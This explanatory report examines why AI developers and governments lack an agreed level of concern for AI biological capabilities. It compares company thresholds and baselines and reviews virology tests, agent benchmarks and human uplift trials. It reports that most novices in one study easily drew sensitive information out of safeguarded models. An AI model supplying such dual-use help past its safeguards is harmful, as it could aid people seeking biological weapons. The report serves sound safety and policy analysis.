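# Why there is no agreed level of concern for AI biological capabilities, and what that does to standards

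## What it means to agree on a level of concern

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can answer questions about laboratory work, help plan experiments and design new proteins. Researchers use them to develop vaccines and drugs, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes therefore test new systems for such abilities, often before release, but they have no agreed rule for what to do with the results. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers and policymakers had "not yet broadly agreed" on which features of a model most raise the risk to the public. More than a year later, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) still found no clear and consistently applied boundaries in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

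People disagree about the level of concern, meaning how strong a response a given capability calls for. Responses range from doing nothing to withholding the model altogether.

### The systems, the tests and the safeguards

Two kinds of AI system matter here. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mostly on text. They can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed or write code to analyse the data. Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological entities. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA and can generate long new stretches of it. Definitions of biological AI models vary a little. Pannu and colleagues include any model that can meaningfully manipulate large amounts of biological data, while *Dual-use artificial intelligence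 and biology* (2026) restricts the term to models trained on substantial amounts of biological data other than ordinary language.

The distinction between language models and specialised biological tools is becoming less clear in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models can now operate these tools for a user, so a person may get results from software that they could not run themselves.

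A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model for abilities that could cause harm. It can be a set of exam questions, a red-teaming exercise in which experts try to draw harmful help out of the model, or a human uplift study in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, so it depends on the baseline, which is whatever the second group has instead of the model (usually the internet). Law and treaties restrict work on actual weapons, so researchers mostly substitute harmless tasks that call for similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

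Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse. Developers can filter out harmful requests and answers, limit the riskiest functions to vetted users, or leave dangerous data out of training. They also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone with a copy can run the model privately and remove its protections.

### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold links tests to safeguards. A company or government sets it in advance so that everyone knows which finding calls for a response. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) has the most convenient list of possible thresholds. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

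| Kind of threshold | Where the line lies | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A described ability that could pose unacceptable risk without safeguards | Easier to measure than risk, and a better guide to risk than computing power | Less direct than a risk threshold |
| Compute | An amount of computing power used in training | Fairly simple to measure | More computing power does not always mean more risk |
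| Outcome-based | A scenario of harm, such as a non-expert making a weapon with AI help | Connects the model to real-world harm | Complete, realistic scenarios are hard to write and to test |
| Risk | A stated likelihood and severity of harm | Addresses risk itself | Future risk is very hard to estimate reliably |

Compute thresholds are the crudest of the four. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model that learned mainly from biological sequences and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is even less reliable as a guide to the harm the model might cause. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. By then, Pannu and colleagues note, developers had already built genome models above this threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues,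 2025), which polled 166 experts in 2024, found wide agreement that compute alone should never determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

Risk thresholds, by contrast, are defined in terms of what people care about, but nobody can measure risk well. Experts in the same survey wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions. When asked whether exceeding one should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release, their average answer was exactly neutral. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current methods for estimating risk.

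Most companies have settled on capability thresholds, and in biology they use roughly the same one. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This agreement is useful, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that "significantly" is ambiguous and that each developer has to judge for itself how much help is acceptable. The Forum also warns that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles, such as finding a laboratory, so it recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards.

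### From a test result to a response

Getting from an evaluation to a level of concern takes three steps, each of which answers a different question:

1. **Capability.** What can the model do, or help people do?
2. **Harm.** How much does that change the harm to be expected in the world?
3. **Tolerance.** Is the change acceptable?

Evaluations measure capability, and only for the tasks, people and baseline that the testers chose. A high score on an exam shows that a model can answer those questions. It takes a different test to show whether a person with that model would get further in a laboratory, which is also a question of capability.

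For the harm step, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a simple formula. Take one route to an attack and multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

For each route, the formula subtracts the expected harm in a world without the AI system from the expected harm in a world with it, then adds up the differences. A model could raise expected harm by leading more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or making a success more damaging. Anterola and colleagues also scale the harm down when only vetted users have access, and allow for scaling it up when anyone can download the weights.

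Both of these steps are empirical and have right answers, even where nobody can find them yet. In biology, nobody can yet find them with any precision. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method there, they judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold. Thin evidence is a reason for wide error bars, but the number of successful attacks is still a question of fact.

How much risk to tolerate is a separate question. Two people could know the exact increase in expected harm and still disagree about whether to accept it, because they weigh the medical benefits differently or have different views about imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. More data will not settle that disagreement. In their parallel work on cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues likewise write that the calculation "does not determine release decisions".

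The division is not perfectly clean, because value judgements shape what the empirical steps measure. Somebody has to decide which harms to count. Expected harm is also an average, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death. Many people reject that equation and would give extra weight to the catastrophe. Pannu and colleagues, for instance, want evaluators to look first at capabilities that could lead to pandemics, even though ordinary biosafety practice focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. Once somebody has made these judgements, though, the empirical questions have answers.

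### One model, three regulators

Suppose a company builds a new language model, and regulators in three invented countries, Arden, Brell and Corvia, must decide how to respond. The model beats specialist virologists on a written test. In a laboratory trial, novices who use it do barely better than novices with only the internet. All three regulators accept both results. Arden lets the company release the model unchanged, Brell requires filters, and Corvia bans the model.

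The two findings resemble real ones. Chan and colleagues describe a virology test on which the leading model scored about twice as high as the experts, and a trial with 153 participants in which access to AI did not significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks.

Some made-up numbers show where the regulators disagree. All three believe that without AI, there would be two serious attempts at a biological attack each year, one attempt in a thousand would succeed, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people on average. They therefore expect 20 deaths a year without AI (2 × 0.001 × 10,000).

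Arden's scientists rely on the laboratory trial. They think attackers fail because they lack hands-on skill, which written advice does not supply, so they estimate that the model raises the chance of success by only a twentieth, adding one expected death a year. The scientists in Brell and Corvia suspect that the trial missed something because it tested only novices. People with some university biology might ask better questions and get more out of the answers. These scientists estimate that the model doubles the chance of success, adding 20 expected deaths a year. Everyone agrees that filters would prevent nine tenths of the added harm.

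The next step is to set a tolerance. Given the model's potential benefits to medicine, Arden and Brell will each accept up to 5 added expected deaths a year, while Corvia will accept up to 0.5.

| | Arden | Brell | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added expected deaths a year, no filters | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Added expected deaths a year, with filters | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Most that the regulator will accept | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
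| Response | Nothing | Filters | Withhold |

Arden and Brell disagree only at the harm step, about how much risk there is. They would accept the same amount of risk, so better evidence could bring them to agree. If a larger trial that included trained biologists as well as novices convinced Arden that the figure was 20, Arden would insist on filters too.

Brell and Corvia agree on every fact, including how well the filters work, but disagree about how much risk to accept. Corvia wants a safer world than Brell does and will give up more to get it. No experiment will change either position, so they can agree only by arguing or bargaining over the acceptable level of risk.

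Arden and Corvia disagree at both steps, which makes their dispute the easiest to misdiagnose. Settling the science would narrow their disagreement but not end it. If Arden accepts Corvia's estimate after years of research, it will require filters, but Corvia will still withhold the model. If Corvia accepts Arden's estimate instead, it will allow the model with filters, but Arden will still require nothing.

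Countries can also agree on a response without agreeing on the reasons for it. Suppose a fourth country, Dunmark, has Arden's low estimate of the harm and Corvia's low tolerance for it. Dunmark expects one added death without filters, which it considers too many, and a tenth of a death with them, which it accepts. It therefore requires filters, as Brell does. The two could sign the same standard while disagreeing about both the science and the values. Their agreement would be fragile, because if a trial confirmed Brell's higher estimate, Brell would still require filters but Dunmark would withhold the model.

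### How thresholds came to carry this weight

Thresholds began as company policy in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a first safety framework setting out which model abilities would oblige them to strengthen protections. Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they had chosen them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

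Calling a risk "intolerable" implies a limit on how much risk is acceptable, but the commitments left each company free to define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. Most chose to describe capabilities, which are easier to test for. However, one cannot tell from capabilities alone how much risk a company is prepared to accept.

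A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to identify thresholds with companies, civil society and academics, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted that the companies' commitments would speed up the creation of shared standards.

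Many more frameworks followed the commitments, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Shared standards have developed more slowly. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were still describing thresholds that companies had set ad hoc and with limited justification, often using private tests that outsiders could not check. This is close to letting AI companies alone set the thresholds, which had the lowest support of the 98 statements that Schuett and colleagues put to their panel of experts.

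## How companies word their biological thresholds, and compared with what

Companies set their biological thresholds independently, but most chose much the same one, which a model crosses if it can give significant help to non-experts. The Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of six of its members in May 2025 and called this an "emerging consensus". Two companies that accept this threshold can still classify the same model differently, because they use different words for how much help is too much, who receives it and what counts as success, and they measure the help against different baselines.

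### Help to non-experts

The shared threshold is the lower of the two that Anthropic and OpenAI each use. Anthropic calls it CB-1, OpenAI calls it High and Google DeepMind calls it CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1. In the table, the first three rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The other three use wording the Forum collected in May 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

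| Company | How much help | To whom | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
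| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Actors with low to medium resources | Act out the company's "reference scenarios" | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | "Material uplift" | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift" | Someone of medium skill, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Not stated |
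| Meta | "Sufficient" capabilities to succeed | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Complete complex chemical and biological workflows | Research and tools available now |

OpenAI's text is the oldest of the top three and may soon be replaced. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after a forthcoming model, Astra, came close to its top threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 version. OpenAI has also copied the biological thresholds, almost word for word, into its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law.

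Small differences in wording can change what a threshold covers. Anthropic's previous lower threshold, CBRN-3, covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, while the current one covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" them. Read literally, a model that could help a novice produce a weapon but not deploy it would have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic may not have intended this, and it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, but an outside auditor would have only the text to go on. OpenAI's threshold covers creating a threat but not deploying it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on the blog AI Lab Watch found it unclear which capability that threshold refers to.

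Google DeepMind's threshold describes a consequence, more expected harm on a severe scale, whereas most of the companies describe what a model could help someone do. Google DeepMind's staff therefore have to estimate how capability turns into harm before they can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Anterola and colleagues found the same difference between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks, and pointed out that a capability could meet OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. The same thing could happen in biology if a company's staff reasoned like Arden's scientists.

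### Help to experts

The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. Once the help goes to experts, the companies diverge.

A model reaches Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a novel weapon, in place of one of the few world-leading specialists (the policy suggests hundreds) the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The company reworded this threshold in May 2026.

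A model can reach OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human involvement. The autonomous route also covers agents that governments already regulate. Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, has no autonomous route, so a model that could work alone, but only on known agents, might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold but not CB-2.

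Microsoft's top level includes both expert work on highly dangerous novel threats and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known threat. The second kind of help would count towards the lower threshold under OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording.

Google DeepMind has no upper biological threshold. In April 2026 it added a level below its existing one, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the earlier warning but objected that the company never explains what separates significant from severe. Without that explanation the two levels are hard to tell apart, because they are otherwise almost the same.

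The companies would also respond very differently to a model that reached their upper thresholds. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. At its CB-2 threshold, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses, and would advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security for model weights, but it does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

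### What the words leave open

None of the six companies puts a number on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" in its threshold. OpenAI comes closest to explaining its wording, by giving examples in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model over the lower threshold gives information much like a conversation with a specialist would. A non-specialist would struggle to find this information on the open internet or in manuals, and it leads to successful troubleshooting. However, OpenAI's examples for the tier below already include step-by-step guidance and help with common failures. The difference seems to be whether the user could have found the help elsewhere and whether it works. The baseline is also inconsistent, because the threshold specifies the tools of 2021 while the example refers to the open internet without giving a date.

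A numerical threshold would help, but it would have to use the right measure. Suppose one model raises novices' chance of success at a task from 0.1% to 0.5%, and another raises it from 50% to 60% at an equally dangerous task. The first model multiplies the success rate by five but adds only four successes per thousand attempts. The second multiplies it by only 1.2 but adds a hundred. Expected harm depends on the number of added successes, so a threshold based only on the ratio would flag the less dangerous model.

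Companies have a reason for staying vague. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests may miss new risks or turn out stricter than the threshold requires, and that its most accurate tests change often. OpenAI does set scores in advance, which it calls indicative thresholds, but reaching one means only that a model may have crossed the threshold itself. An internal committee then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Leaving room for judgment is sensible while the science is moving quickly, but it makes the thresholds hard to compare. Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. The Forum suggests that companies agree on what "significant" means, but proposes no definition.

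"Novice" is nearly as vague. Someone with a science or engineering degree could be a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory or a microbiology graduate who has spent two years in one. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" might include a biologist with a doctorate in a different speciality. Google DeepMind classifies people by resources instead of skill, so a talented virologist with no money might count but a rich amateur might not. Anthropic's old CBRN-3 threshold was the most exact. It described attackers with funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start. The current version omits those details, which matter for testing because a trial that gives complete beginners a few weeks is a poor guide to what science graduates could do in a year.

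Some thresholds also distinguish between known and novel agents. OpenAI's lower threshold covers only known threats and part of its upper one covers only novel ones, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains how different from a known agent something must be to count as novel. The division also leaves out experts working with known agents. Microsoft has a Medium level for a model that gives a person with a relevant PhD some help with a known threat. OpenAI puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in its bottom tier, for which it requires no special safeguards. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much help such experts need and how many of them would ever want to cause harm, and the thresholds don't address either question.

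Companies also disagree about scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's compliance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore fall under the compliance framework but not meet the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm, though the biological thresholds in the two documents are practically identical. Anthropic uses the word "catastrophic" for things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

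Finally, Amazon and Meta ask whether people would succeed "reliably" or "consistently", while Anthropic and OpenAI do not. How much this difference matters depends on how many people try. Suppose each attempt is unreliable, with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% if two people try independently, and about 63% if a hundred do. A company that waits for reliable success implicitly assumes that few people will try, or that failed attempts will get them caught. The Frontier Model Forum regards reliability as potentially important to real-world harm, and adds that developers should consider the whole supply chain, including protections unrelated to AI.

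### The choice of baseline

The right-hand column of the table may matter more than any of these definitions. Suppose 2% of novices can complete a difficult task with the tools of a few years ago, and 5% can with today's tools, including existing AI models. A company then builds a new model, and 6% of novices succeed with it.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift |
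|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 2% | 6% | 3 times |
| Today's tools | 5% | 6% | 1.2 times |

If a company decided that a doubling was "significant", the same undisputed measurements would put the model well over the threshold against the old baseline and well under it against the current one.

OpenAI's baseline of 2021 predates ChatGPT, so it counts all the help that modern chatbots give. Anthropic's CBRN-3 used "2023-level online resources", which may or may not include that year's chatbots. Anthropic has since removed that comparison from its lower threshold without replacing it. Only a footnote to the upper threshold still gives a date, and it suggests comparing the team with one that has nothing better than the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind avoids dates by imagining a world without generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and the like. Its baseline still moves, though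 more slowly, as textbooks, laboratory equipment and ordinary software improve. Amazon and Meta compare their models with whatever is available now, so a company's previous model becomes part of the baseline for its next one.

The Frontier Model Forum sees merit in a baseline fixed to one year, because if the baseline improves along with the models, uplift can stay flat or even fall while the models become much more dangerous in absolute terms. But the Forum also worries that a fixed year is too inflexible to last, and it leaves the choice open.

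Measuring uplift against the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021, has two practical drawbacks. Once one model has crossed the threshold, every later model of equal or greater ability crosses it too, so the threshold no longer separates small advances from large ones. The uplift is also difficult to test, because researchers would need a control group using the internet as it was in 2021. They can forbid participants to use chatbots, but they cannot easily remove AI-written material from the web or make people forget what chatbots have taught them.

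### Judging a model by what it adds

The current baseline rests on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to a world that already contains the others. If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model, withholding a model does little to stop the attacker and deprives legitimate researchers of a useful tool. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

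This is a good argument when the competitor's model is about as helpful and attackers are able and willing to use it. A competitor's model behind strong filters is a poor substitute for one without them. A free model that takes expensive hardware and some expertise to run is also a poor substitute, at least for the novices whom the lower threshold is supposed to cover.

Even when the assumptions hold, small increases can compound into a large one. Suppose novices' success rate starts at 5% and five new models each multiply it by 1.2. The rate rises to 6%, 7.2%, 8.6%, 10.4% and finally 12.4%. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest, but together they have multiplied the rate by about 2.5, and it is now more than six times the 2% that novices managed with the old tools. A company that compared each model only with the previous one would never have found a significant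 increase.

Marginal analysis can also miss risk even if progress stops. Suppose two companies release equally capable models at the same time, and either model would raise novices' success rate from 2% to 6%. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use the other and the rate stays at 6%. Each company can therefore correctly say that its own model adds no risk, even though the two models together cause the whole increase and withdrawing both would return the rate to 2%.

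Marginal risk is still the right measure for a company that is making a single decision and cannot influence its competitors. A government or standards body's rule would apply to all the companies at once, so it should compare a world in which every model covered by the rule offers the dangerous help with a world in which none does. That favours a fixed baseline for any common standard, except for help from models that the rule cannot reach, such as models that people have already downloaded.

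This exception is important because of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model once copies have spread. If the baseline is the tools available now, a single open release raises it for everyone, and later models show less uplift even if they are just as helpful. If the baseline is 2021, the release doesn't affect whether later models cross the threshold, but it may well affect what stronger safeguards on those models can achieve.

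The comparison also changes when a developer is deciding whether to publish weights. A filtered commercial model with the same underlying ability does not show that an open release would be harmless, because users of the open version could remove its protections. OpenAI accounts for part of this by matching its tests to the access people will have. If it plans to release the weights, for example, its testers may train the model further, as an attacker could, to see what it can then do.

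### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI and Google DeepMind exclude competitors from their baselines but take them into account when choosing safeguards. A company can therefore weaken its safeguards for a model that is still over the threshold.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also publicly admit the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up. These are real constraints, but being "more protective" than a developer with almost no protections is not a demanding standard. The decision depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk would not rise, which is too easy to reach in the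 two-company example.

Google DeepMind's provisions are looser. When it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected. It may also accept weaker security for model weights if competitors with similar models have weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Unlike OpenAI, it does not require itself to announce such a decision. It does acknowledge that its security recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them.

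Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the lower biological threshold, its plan does not depend on what competitors do, and it promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now.

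Elsewhere, Anthropic does allow arguments from marginal risk. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Its most specific promises about competitors, such as delaying development when it has a clear lead, apply only to models that can automate AI research, so crossing a biological threshold does not trigger them.

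Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. They propose a common minimum for all companies. Without one, each company has to judge how careful its competitors are. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test its protections directly. A competitor can also try to get past a closed model's filters, but it cannot inspect the monitoring or the security around the weights, and may have to rely on the developer's account of both.

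## What tests and trials show about AI help with biology

Leading AI systems now score far above specialists on written tests of practical biology, and people who use them write better plans. But in the largest public laboratory trial, AI did not help beginners complete the hardest set of tasks. These findings leave a lot of room for disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

There is also more evidence from written tests than from trials with people, because the tests are cheap enough for developers to run on one model after another, while trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers, of which only Anthropic had run such a trial. That trial had eight to ten people in each group.

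### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, some shown in images. Candidates must pick out all the true statements from a list, which is much harder than choosing one answer out of four. Expert virologists average about 22%, although they have 15 to 30 minutes per question and can look things up.

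According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties by early 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, more than two and a half times the expert average.

Anthropic counts any score at or above the expert average as notable. That threshold was useful while models scored below it, but the company's leading models now all score well above it. Their scores are so close together that updating the testing software can reverse their order. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version, but trailed it by 55% to 59% on the updated version.

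A test is saturated when new models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. In April 2026, Anthropic left several biology tests out of its results because an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already saturated them. Scores on the remaining tests can also mislead. Two long virology tasks have a notable level of 80%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 77% on one of them, slightly less than two earlier models. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earn marks, and did not think the model was less capable.

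Written tests are better at ruling out danger than at showing that it exists. A model that fails a virology exam probably can't help anyone much with virology, but one that passes might be very helpful, or might help only people who already know what to ask. Written tests are now roughly at the point where every model passes, so the results no longer provide reassurance, but they don't prove that the models are dangerous.

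### Tests of AI agents

Models can now work as agents, which run programs, search the web and check their own work over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models as agents on three biology tasks that can be done on a computer: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, writing code for a laboratory robot, and solving a dual-use design problem with no published solution. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming attempted the same tasks. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

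The biologists scored an average of 33%, 20% and 22% on the three tasks. Every model beat the median biologist on each task it did not refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote perfect robot code in all ten attempts. The models did worst on the third task, which required a new idea more than good knowledge of existing methods.

Liu and colleagues then tried the robot code in a real laboratory. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote the code, and a person ran it and passed back any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than the model had in simulation, so results on a computer don't always get worse in the laboratory. But this was a favourable case, because it involved one standard procedure and a commercial kit with instructions, and the robot did the handling that beginners find difficult.

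The comparison with experts is also weaker than it looks. Only nine to thirteen biologists completed each task, for a flat fee of $200. The tasks required both biology and programming, and some biologists lost marks for faulty code. In a real laboratory, a biologist who couldn't program would ask a colleague who could. The benchmark is strong evidence that one agent can combine skills that few people have together, but weaker evidence that the agent knows more biology than the experts.

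Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. Three of the newest models refused every attempt at the dual-use problem, even though Liu and colleagues had worded it to hide its purpose. Those attempts therefore don't show how well the models could have done.

### Plans on paper

The first trials with people tested whether AI helped them plan an attack. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, ran one of the earliest, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Their 36 participants included experts, students and novices. Those who used one model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, and those who used another scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. The participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

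In the same year, OpenAI tested a less restricted research version of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Again, neither gain was statistically significant, but the experts seemed to benefit more, which matters for thresholds written around novices. These trials are now mostly of historical interest because their models are several generations old.

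Anthropic has since set a more demanding task, in which biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus already described in print. In trials of two Claude models from 2025, people with the model scored 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as people without it, just short of the ratio of 2 that Anthropic treated as a signal.

In April 2026, the company reported a new round with Claude Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

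| Group | Participants or runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The people using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. However, nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

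Opus 4.6 is newer and generally stronger than Opus 4.5, yet its users had more critical failures. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, which may explain part of the difference. Each group had ten people, so chance may explain the rest. Trials of this size can detect a large jump in ability but are poor at tracking gradual progress from one model to the next.

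Anthropic points out that the procedure is difficult for experts to carry out, even with a perfect written protocol.

### Novices at a computer

The largest gains come from a study in which novices did no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of difficult problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming skill, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without. The AI users could consult several leading models from mid-2025. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

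Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Four of the eight problem sets had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

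The models often scored higher working alone than the novices did with their help. This makes the headline figure less surprising. If a model can already answer a question, a novice only needs to copy the answer, though some novices made it worse. The result still matters to anyone who assumed that beginners couldn't get expert-level answers from a chatbot, but this kind of task tests only whether they can produce correct written answers.

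The comparison with experts is also flawed, because the experts had at most half an hour for each question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. Other features of the design probably made AI look less helpful than it was. For example, in the longest virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the scientific paper the task was based on, which gave the internet-only group a head start, but did not provide it to the models.

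### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work, where they can't just copy out a successful result. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters.

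The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, received no instruction beyond safety training, and had to choose their own materials from a long list. Three of the five tasks used a harmless virus and stood in for the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

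The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 others (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting beginners' success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half.

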